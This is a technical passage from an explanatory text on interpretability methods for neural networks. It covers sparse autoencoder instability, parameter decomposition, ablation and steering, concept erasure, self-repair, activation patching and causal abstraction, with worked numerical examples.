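Features often split when an SAE's dictionary is made larger. If SAEs discovered the network's own units, a larger dictionary should add missing features and leave the existing ones alone. An entry for "bank" might split into separate entries for investment banks and river banks, which would be an improvement, or into several entries that detect the word in slightly different contexts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, compared transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 entries. For 57 per cent of the active entries in the smaller one, they found more than one similar direction in the larger one.

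Absorption is a more troublesome fault. Suppose the token "short" activates two features, "starts with S" and "short", along perpendicular directions, each with a value of 1. If the SAE uses a separate entry for each feature, the activations add up to 2. If the "short" entry instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the vector alone with an activation of √2, about 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favors solutions in which the "starts with S" entry is inactive on "short".

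An experimenter who then removed the "starts with S" entry would see no effect on "short", and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter of that word. Barez and colleagues recommend checking for absorption by training a probe for the same property and looking for inputs where the probe responds strongly but the entry doesn't.

Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning a complete list of features that can't be divided further. They inserted entries from a large SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed features. Others could replace entries that were already there. The researchers then trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It broke many of them into simpler parts, so the entries in large SAEs can often be divided further. An entry for Einstein,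 for example, became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Dictionaries of the same size can also contain different features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Dictionaries with 131,000 entries shared only about 30 per cent of their features across seeds.

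In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined which features disappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, differing only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as present in another SAE if one of that SAE's directions had an overlap of at least 0.7 with it. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them.

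The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and automatic descriptions of them more often mentioned fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for the difference in frequency. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more.

Longer training reduced the share of unstable features only to about 8 per cent. The standard SAE with a penalty had almost no unstable features, but its dictionary was less complete, accounting for 83 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity.

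Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features are different coordinates for the same subspace. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in one plane. Different SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. They also found the plane but represented it with different features, so a typical feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

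In GPT-2, the subspace containing one run's unstable features also described other runs' unstable features well, but it took up roughly 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions. Even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60 per cent of a typical vector's squared length. The subspace is also much too large to test as a single variable.

The pattern may not hold everywhere. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for shared subspaces in a model that predicts protein structure. Features for individual amino acids occupied similar subspaces across seeds, but groups of features for longer patterns (motifs) did not. The analysis tried only one way of grouping the motif features, so another might have revealed a shared subspace.

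An entry's apparent meaning is weak evidence too. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and language models still wrote plausible descriptions of the entries. A random network's activations still reflect patterns in the real text it receives, even though the network has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a random GPT-2. Some entries scored highly for interpretability, but very few reappeared across seeds, so checking reproducibility revealed a failure that was not visible from the descriptions.

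When researchers already know which property they want to detect, ordinary probes are an alternative to SAEs. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 classification datasets, including some with few examples or incorrect labels. Probes on SAE features occasionally did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that linear probes on the original activations detected harmful requests better than probes on SAE features, especially unfamiliar kinds of request. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

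One reply to these criticisms is that SAEs are mainly useful for discovering properties nobody thought to label, which a contest on labelled data doesn't measure. Another is that splitting can reveal a real hierarchy of general and specific features. Usha Bhalla and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement between seeds is expected if a concept has several dimensions, because many sets of directions can describe it equally well. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise doubt that there must be one correct decomposition and care more about whether a decomposition matches the network's mechanisms.

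If these replies are right, SAEs are useful for exploration, but we can no longer assume that each dictionary entry is a unit of the network. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend treating a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition, reporting its stability and testing individual features by intervention. They consider supervised methods more direct when the concept is already known.

SAEs are still widely used in 2026, and some work now aims to select more reliable features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept the most reproducible ones and trained briefly from there, which gave a more stable dictionary with almost no loss in reconstruction. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that statistics from a single run can predict which features will reappear in other runs. The best single predictor was how crowded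 a feature's neighbourhood is in the dictionary. This could save researchers from training dozens of SAEs, but the model may not use a feature even if it is stable.

### Decomposing the weights

SAEs describe the results of a network's computation, whereas the weights carry it out. Weight decomposition, also called parameter decomposition, tries to split the weights into parts that each do one job. Most current methods write a weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

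W ≈ Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ

Each piece measures how far the incoming vector h extends along v and multiplies u by that amount, so its output is (v · h)u. If v = (0.6, 0.8), u = (0, 2) and h = (3, 4), then v · h = 5 and the output is (0, 10). The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the pieces can describe computations on features in superposition.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition. This method trains components to add up to the original weights while using only a few of them on each input (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025). It chooses these by attribution, an estimate of how much each component affects the output. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses the simple pieces above and trains a second network to predict which ones are needed for each input. It then weakens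 the pieces predicted to be unnecessary by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same.

Both methods recovered known mechanisms in toy networks. One of the original tests used the network described earlier, with 50 neurons and 100 features. That network's apparent computation in superposition later turned out to be an artifact of the set-up.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. For each piece and token, a second network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1. The method may then multiply the piece by any number from g to 1, so it can remove the piece entirely if g is 0 but can't change it if g is 1. Training rewards low importances, pieces that few inputs need, and outputs that stay the same under both random removals and the most damaging removals that a search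 can find.

Removing the unimportant pieces in every combination is a stricter test than removing them all together. Suppose two pieces contribute +3 and −3 to an output. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output by 3, so both must count as important. The test also excludes a useless decomposition that has a separate piece for every training example and works only while all the other pieces are switched off, because switching the others on in arbitrary combinations would make the output wrong.

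VPD ended up using about 10,000 pieces, with an average of 205 needed per token. When Bushnaq and colleagues raised the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. This suggests that VPD largely avoids splitting. VPD also found computations spread over several attention heads. For example, removing one piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads.

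In another experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues edited a piece that was active at the start of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its write direction to favour the letter "o", and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. This shows that the piece could control this behaviour, although they had picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the edit did.

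The decomposition is approximate. When the model used only the pieces judged to have any importance, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. A longer search found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changed the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect robustness to such removals would be too strict, because a search can add up many tiny effects that would never matter in practice. Even so, the network may still use a piece whose predicted importance is zero.

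VPD also hasn't solved disagreement between seeds. The average similarity between a piece's direction and its closest match in another run was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with 0.81 for the directions of transcoders trained in the usual way.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) extended weight decomposition to larger models. Its method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), uses the same sparse code to rebuild the activations and to select which pieces of a weight matrix are active. Each piece therefore has a corresponding activation feature. The method also checks the matrix's output directly, which gives a clearer training signal than the model's final output.

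To compare methods, researchers gave a language model four texts that activated one piece and a fifth that activated a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

The comparison used one matrix from each model, so it doesn't show how well VPD would decompose a whole large model. ASPD leaves out the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, because adding it gave mixed or worse results. ASPD may therefore allow the kind of splitting that this requirement was meant to prevent.

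Cao and colleagues also removed pieces of the weights and measured how selectively this changed a chosen feature. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the pieces that ASPD linked to the feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random pieces, while removing those that VPD linked to it was no more selective than removing random ones. However, they measured the changes with a separate SAE at the output of the same matrix, so the result doesn't show that the edits affected the model's answers as selectively.

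## Testing a candidate by removing or adding it

The simplest way to test a candidate feature is to run the network without it, or with more of it, and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Researchers call the first ablation and the second steering. Both are easy to carry out, but the results can mislead, because almost any large change to the activations harms the output, and a network can sometimes work without a feature it normally uses.

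### The procedure

The researcher first chooses a component. Ablating a neuron means overwriting its activation. To ablate a direction v of length 1, the researcher projects it out of the activation vector h:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

This sets the reading along v to zero and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Steering adds a chosen multiple α of the direction, which raises the reading by α:

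h′ = h + αv

An ablated neuron still needs some activation value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 11 for plural subjects and 9 for singular ones, and half of all subjects are plural. The table shows three ways to ablate it when the input is "The queens".

| Replacement | New value | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The number signal disappears, but the value is far outside the neuron's normal range |
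| Mean over many inputs | 10 | The number signal disappears and the value is close to normal, though no real sentence produces it |
| Resampled from another input | 9 or 11 | The value is natural, but it may carry the wrong number or change nothing |

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such replacements on a common scale. They compare an input with a matched one that has the opposite property, and write the new value as

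a = m + λd

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two inputs, d is its original value minus m, and λ is the dose. Here m is 10 and d is 1. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 removes the number signal and −1 gives the neuron its singular value. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −10, which pushes it ten times as far below the midpoint as a singular subject would. If the model then writes "sleeps", or nonsense, we learn little about how it normally uses the neuron.

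The difference between the model's scores for "sleep" and "sleeps" is a more informative measure than its top choice, which may stay the same despite a large shift in the scores. The experiment needs controls, such as a random change of the same size and an unrelated behaviour like the choice of tense. Removing the feature should harm agreement much more than the random change does and hardly affect tense.

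Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour, and steering tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour when the rest of the network is left unchanged. If either of two features can make the verb plural on its own, each is sufficient but not necessary, so removing just one has no effect even though the network uses both. If the verb becomes plural only when both are active, each is necessary but not sufficient.

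### What a projection removes

Suppose sentiment lies along v₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and topic along v₂ = (0.6, −0.8), which are at right angles. If both features have a value of 1, the activation vector is v₁ + v₂ = (1.4, −0.2) and both readings are 1. Setting the first neuron to zero leaves (0, −0.2), so the sentiment reading falls to −0.12 and the topic reading to 0.16. Either loss could explain a change in the output. Projecting out v₁ instead leaves (0.6, −0.8), which reduces the sentiment reading to 0 and keeps the topic reading at 1.

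Now suppose topic lies along (1, 0), which overlaps with v₁. The activation vector becomes (1.8, 0.6), and interference raises both readings to 1.8. Projecting out v₁ leaves (0.36, −0.48), which cuts the topic reading from 1.8 to 0.36. Of the 1.44 lost, 0.8 was interference from sentiment and 0.64 came from topic itself.

A researcher who knew that sentiment had a value of 1 could subtract exactly v₁, leaving (1, 0) and the correct topic reading of 1. Removing an SAE entry likewise subtracts the entry's activation times its direction, so the result is only as accurate as the SAE's estimate of that activation.

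### Erasing a property from a whole layer

A property may occupy many directions. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to remove them all. They trained a linear probe for the property, projected out the directions it used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. They applied the method to the vectors from which BERT predicts words. In the experiment below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94 per cent.

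| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could easily detect where phrases began, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. BERT may have used it in an earlier layer. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing a property would hurt performance.

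Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. If the damage came from losing the property, this should repair it. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so the procedure had removed other information too. This is unsurprising, since the procedure left only 30 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors.

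In the previous section's example of a probe for number, repeated projection removes too much. If number has a value n along (1, 0) and the unrelated feature has a value u along (1, 1), the activation vector is (n + u, u). Projecting out the best probe's direction, (1, −1), leaves both neurons at u + n/2, from which a second probe can still partly read number. Projecting out the second probe's direction then sets both neurons to zero, which removes the unrelated feature too.

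The formula in *LEACE* (2023) avoids this. It makes the activations uncorrelated with a property while changing them as little as possible. In the example, it reads n using (1, −1) but subtracts it along (1, 0), which leaves (u, u) and keeps the unrelated feature intact. According to *MidSteer* (2026), ordinary projection is equivalent to this method if the activations have mean zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance, but real layers rarely meet these conditions.

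In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiment for three properties. With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three. They then tried LEACE and mean projection. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average vector and the average of the rest. For part of speech, each method needed to remove only 12 directions. Word accuracy fell from 94.1 to 90.2 per cent with LEACE and to 86.9 per cent with mean projection, while removing 12 random directions made almost no difference. BERT does seem to use part of speech here, but the effect is 4 to 7 percentage points, compared with the 32 that the original experiment suggested.

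*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear classifiers may still recover a property after more precise erasure with LEACE, and that later layers might do the same. It also describes a refinement, SPLINCE, which preserves the relation between the activations and the labels of the main task. SPLINCE is useful for removing bias without losing accuracy, but less useful for testing whether a model uses a property, because it protects the performance that the test measures.

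*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found a trade-off in every method it tested between removing a property completely and leaving other properties alone. Interventions that changed the property to a different value were more complete and more reliable than those that erased it.

### When removal seems to do nothing

Ablating a component may not change the output if other components carry the same feature. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, trained a language model with 125 million parameters in which some MLP units compute "A and B" or "A and not B". One unit in the first layer separated function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating it changed the model's prediction error by less than 0.001 nats, so the unit looked useless. Oskin then projected the corresponding direction out of the layer's whole output, which removed every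 unit's contribution to that direction. This raised the error 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal length.

That ratio probably exaggerates the direction's importance. Activations usually vary less along a random direction, so projecting one out tends to change them less. A fairer control would match the size of the change in the activations as well as the length of the direction. The damage was also only 1.6 times as great at function words as elsewhere, which suggests that the model uses the direction for other things too. A direction for sentence boundaries had a more specific effect, with a ratio of 228 and damage 4.2 times as great at boundaries as elsewhere.

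Removing components together is another check for redundancy. Oskin found that the special units in any one of the deeper layers were nearly dispensable. Removing the special units from all layers raised the error by 5.16 nats, while the separate effects added up to about 3.5 nats. But removing the same number of randomly chosen ordinary units raised it by 4.63 nats, so most of the joint damage was not specific to the special units.

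Self-repair can hide a component's contribution even if no other component carries the same feature. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating one attention layer could make another compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might have trained a model to cope with such losses.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a model compensates when an attention head, one of the separate units within an attention layer, is ablated. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token, not counting its influence on later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found this self-repair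 in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token.

Perhaps 30 per cent of the effect came from rescaling. A language model scales the residual stream to a standard size before computing its output. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains. In one case, setting a helpful head to zero raised the correct token's score, so a researcher who looked only at the output would have concluded that the head was harmful.

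Ahmad and colleagues argue that much self-repair comes from components that were already opposing the removed one, rather than from backups that switch on after damage. Suppose component A adds 10 to the correct answer's score, and component B subtracts 0.4 times whatever A adds. The total is normally 6. Removing A lowers it to 0, a fall of 6 instead of 10. B therefore seems to have repaired 4, even though it followed the same rule before and after the removal.

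To tell these explanations apart, they gave four language models true and false statements to judge. They varied the dose on the one or two neurons that mattered most in each model and measured the contribution E of many later directions. A backup that switches on at some level of damage should produce a bend in the graph, whereas a fixed response should produce a straight line:

E(λ) = c + γλ

Here c is the direction's contribution at a dose of zero and γ is the strength of its response. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well.

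The relation was roughly linear only for doses between −1 and 1, the range of natural values, and levelled off outside that range. The researchers had also selected directions associated with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the model. Genuine backups may exist too. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined GPT-2 small after ablating three heads that copy names to the output. Two heads that normally oppose the correct name accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair, but some other heads began to contribute only after the ablation.

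Whether self-repair makes an ablation misleading depends on what the researcher wants to measure. In the example with A and B, the fall of 6 correctly measures how much the final score depends on A, but it understates A's direct contribution.

### Steering, and features that detect or drive

Steering has the opposite weakness. With a large enough push, many directions will change the output, often by making it worse. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, therefore measured side effects as well as success. They tried to make two of Google's Gemma models include 500 different concepts in their responses to ordinary instructions. A judge model rated each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean

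3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a rating of zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. The table compares these scores with how well each method could detect the concepts in text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.94 | 0.24 |
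| SAE entry, chosen by its existing label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE entry, chosen using labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

Although the probe was among the best detectors, it was one of the worst ways to steer. This fits the earlier point that the best direction for detecting a property may not be the one along which the network stores it. Choosing SAE entries with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering. For every method, stronger steering made the models worse at following instructions.

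In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) attributed part of the SAEs' poor result to the choice of entries. They distinguished input features, which respond to something in the text, from output features, which promote particular words. One entry in an early layer was active on the word "primary". Moderate steering with it had no relevant effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Another entry, in a later layer, had "hair" among the words it promoted most but did not respond mainly to that word. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few entries scored highly as both kinds of feature.

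When Arad and colleagues kept only entries that strongly promoted their associated words, the SAE score on AxBench rose to 0.55 in one layer and 0.47 in another, two to three times the published scores. The filter explains only part of this increase, because unfiltered entries already scored 0.29 and 0.39 in their set-up, and the filtered average leaves out the concepts whose entries failed. They identified output features by steering at ten times the strongest activation of any entry on the prompt, which is a sensible way to find entries that can control a model but gives weak evidence of what those entries do at normal strength.

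Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) chose SAE entries by matching their activations to users' topic tags on posts in Stack Exchange forums. For several forums, the steering scores were close to those of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but below those of prompting. The entries worked almost as well when the researchers skipped the test for output features. Good labels based on activations can therefore identify entries with the expected causal effect, at least for popular topics. Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model.

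Others have found activations to be a poor guide to an entry's causal effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the entries most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) describe a model completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the entry that ranked first in a search based on activations hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the entry ranked 23rd changed the activations much less, but raised the probability from 35 to 40 per cent.

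Guo and colleagues recommend predicting an intervention's effect from the model's gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to a tiny change in each activation:

predicted effect = Δ · ∇F

Here Δ is the planned change to the activations and ∇F is the gradient of the output. In tests that removed single SAE entries from four models, the prediction based on these two quantities was right about whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. Predictions from a linear probe were right in only 17 to 35 per cent, partly because the probe used only the last token and so predicted no effect for entries active elsewhere.

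The gradient is reliable only for small changes. Its predictions were still useful when Guo and colleagues steered by an amount equal to an entry's highest observed activation. At five times that amount, the actual effect per unit of steering differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases. To learn what a feature normally does, a researcher should therefore test several steering strengths within its natural range. Testing in varied contexts also helps. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measures how consistent a steering effect is across contexts and how far it spreads to other features.

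## Testing a candidate by swapping its value between inputs

Removing a feature shows at most that the behaviour gets worse, which many kinds of damage can cause. Giving the feature the value it has on another input is a more demanding test, because the researcher can predict what the new output should be. To test the plural feature, the researcher records its value on "The queen", then runs the model on "The queens" and overwrites the feature with the recorded value. If the feature represents number and the model uses it to choose the verb, the output should change from "sleep" to "sleeps". The test doesn't succeed if the model produces nonsense or only gives "sleep" a lower probability.

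Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, or activation patching. They run the network on one input, the base, and replace the feature's value with the value it takes on another input, the source. On the dose scale in the previous section, a swap with a matched source is a dose of −1. The new value is always one that the feature takes on a real input, but it may never occur naturally together with the rest of the base run.

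A swap is most informative when the predicted output differs from the outputs of both runs. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from addition. The base is "17 + 25 =", the source is "30 + 47 =", and the hypothesis is that some feature records whether to carry a one. The base needs a carry and the source doesn't, so after the swap the model should answer 32, which random damage is unlikely to produce. If the model didn't use the feature, the answer would stay at 42, and if the feature held the whole answer, it would change to 77.

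### Choosing the inputs and the outcome measure

The difference between the two inputs determines what a swap can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations also reflect that the text is in English and that it states a fact about a location, and ablation could disturb any of this. If the source is "The Louvre is in", a successful swap identifies a component that processes the landmark. If the source is the Colosseum phrase in Italian, a successful swap identifies a component that processes the language. Neither source can reveal a component that recognises statements about locations, because that component has the same value in both runs, even though the model may need it.

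Small differences between sources can separate properties that usually go together, such as which name is the answer and its position. In the base "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the correct answer is "Mary", the second of the two names. Changing the start of the second sentence to "Mary gave" produces a source whose answer is "John", the first name. Also reversing the names in the first sentence produces another source whose answer is still "John", but "John" is now the second name. A component that records the answer's position should therefore change the base output when its value comes from the first source, but not when it comes from the second.

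As with ablation, the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers is a good outcome measure. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to probabilities, which distort partial effects. If only two answers are possible, adding 2 to the right answer's score raises its probability from 27 to 73 per cent if that answer was 1 point behind, but only from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent if it was 4 points ahead. If accuracy is the measure, the whole effect can be attributed to whichever component happens to move the right answer into first place.

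The score difference can also mislead. A model that is confidently wrong will seem to improve if a swap only damages it, because its score for the wrong answer falls. Researchers should also check the two scores separately.

### The direction of the swap

Experimenters often call the input that produces the behaviour of interest "clean" and the altered input "corrupted". Copying a component's clean value into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying its corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two tests can give opposite results.

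Suppose components A and B are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run, and the researcher swaps one at a time.

| Swap | Output needs both A and B | Output needs either A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean value into corrupted run | No effect | Restores the behaviour |
| Corrupted value into clean run | Destroys the behaviour | No effect |

As with ablation and steering, swapping in one direction misses components that can each do the job alone, and swapping in the other misses components that are needed together. A researcher who swaps in only one direction can wrongly conclude that neither of two components matters. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore recommends combining the two directions.

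Restoring a late component can also make earlier ones look irrelevant. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted input is two random words. Corrupting either the head or the neuron in the clean run prevents the completion. In the corrupted run, restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head alone does not. The neuron's clean value already reflects the head's output, so this result doesn't show that the head is unnecessary.

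### Comparing a network with an algorithm

To judge a swap, the researcher has to know what should happen, and for complicated behaviour this requires an explicit hypothesis about the computation. The theory of causal abstraction treats both the hypothesised algorithm and the network as sets of variables that determine one another. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two respond alike to matching interventions:

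τ(network after *i*) = algorithm after ω(*i*)

Here *i* is an intervention on the network, ω(*i*) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. An algorithm can match the network's output on every input and still fail this test, because the network may compute that output differently.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network for which we can check this by hand. The network receives two pairs of numbers, and we will use only 0 and 1. It outputs yes if the numbers are the same within both pairs or different within both pairs, and no otherwise. For example, the output is yes for (1, 1, 0, 0), where both pairs match, and for (0, 1, 1, 0), where neither does. It is no for (1, 1, 0, 1), where only the first pair matches.

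The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the first pair matches, B₂ records whether the second pair matches, and the answer is yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal. The network has four units in its first hidden layer:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The sum d₁ = h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and d₂ = h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(d₁ − d₂), ReLU(d₂ − d₁), d₁ and d₂. The output weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so the output is

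y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99d₁ − 0.99d₂)

The network answers yes if y is 0 and no if y is positive. The minus signs matter because with weights of +0.99, y would be 1.98 when neither pair matches, and the network would wrongly answer no. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger version of the network, in which these weights are −(1 − ε) for a small number ε.

If the network implements the algorithm, hidden units 3 and 4 together should do what B₂ does in the algorithm. The table shows what happens when we copy the values of both units from a source into a base.

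| Run | h₃, h₄ | y | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Source (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1, 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Base with units 3 and 4 from the source | 1, 0 | 0.01 | No | No |

In the algorithm, B₁ keeps its value from the base, where the first pair matches, and B₂ takes its value from the source, where the second pair doesn't. The answer should therefore be no, and the network gives that answer, although it answered yes in both original runs. The swap also meets Harding's misrepresentation criterion, because units 3 and 4 now indicate that the second pair differs when it matches, and this makes the network answer incorrectly.

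One swap is not enough. The usual summary is interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = swaps that give the output the algorithm predicts / all swaps tested

The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source. Swapping units 3 and 4 together gives the predicted answer every time, so IIA is 100 per cent. Swapping unit 3 alone gives the predicted answer in 176 cases, or 69 per cent. It fails, for example, when the base's second pair matches and the source's is (0, 1), because unit 3 is then 0 in both runs and the swap changes nothing. A swap that never changed anything would score 50 per cent, so swapping unit 3 does better than chance, but the unit is only part of the variable.

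The test is valid only for values that real inputs produce. In this alignment, equal values of h₃ and h₄ mean that the second pair matches. If we set both units to 1, the network behaves as though the pair differs. No input produces that combination, so this result doesn't count against the alignment.

When the base and source are the same input, IIA equals ordinary accuracy. IIA rarely reaches 100 per cent in trained networks, and when it falls short, researchers treat the algorithm as an approximation of what the network computes.

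### Distributed alignment search

The example works because its designers gave each variable its own neurons. Training seldom does this, so a researcher who swaps only whole neurons may miss a variable that exists. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 (false) or 1 (true). Its hidden neurons are

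h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q, h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Let the base be p = 0, q = 1 and the source p = 1, q = 1. The hidden activations are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). Copying p from the source should make the answer "true". But if we copy the first neuron, the activations become (0.60, 0.94), which add up to 1.54, and the answer is still "false".

The weights have rotated the inputs by 20 degrees, and we can undo this:

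y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = p, y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = q

In these coordinates the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying y₁ from the source gives (1, 1). Rotating back gives activations of (0.60, 1.28), which sum to 1.88, so the network outputs "true". Across all 16 combinations of base and source, swapping y₁ always gives the predicted answer, whereas swapping the first neuron does so in 15. The score of 15 is less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithm predicts "false" in 12 of the 16 cases, so a network that always output "false" would score 12. Test pairs should include enough cases in which the algorithm predicts that the swap will change the answer.

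In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it as follows:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of coordinates, k, that may carry the variable. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.
2. The network runs on a base and a source, and a rotation R re-expresses both activation vectors in new coordinates.
3. The first k coordinates of the source replace those of the base.
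4. The inverse rotation turns the result back into ordinary activations, and the rest of the network computes an output.
5. The loss is high if the network gives a low probability to the output that the algorithm predicts. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the loss over many pairs.
6. The researcher measures IIA on held-out pairs, which played no part in training. A high score on the training pairs alone could mean that R merely fits those examples.

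If k is 1 and the chosen coordinate lies along a direction v of length 1, the swap is

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base)v

This moves the reading along v to its value in the source and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

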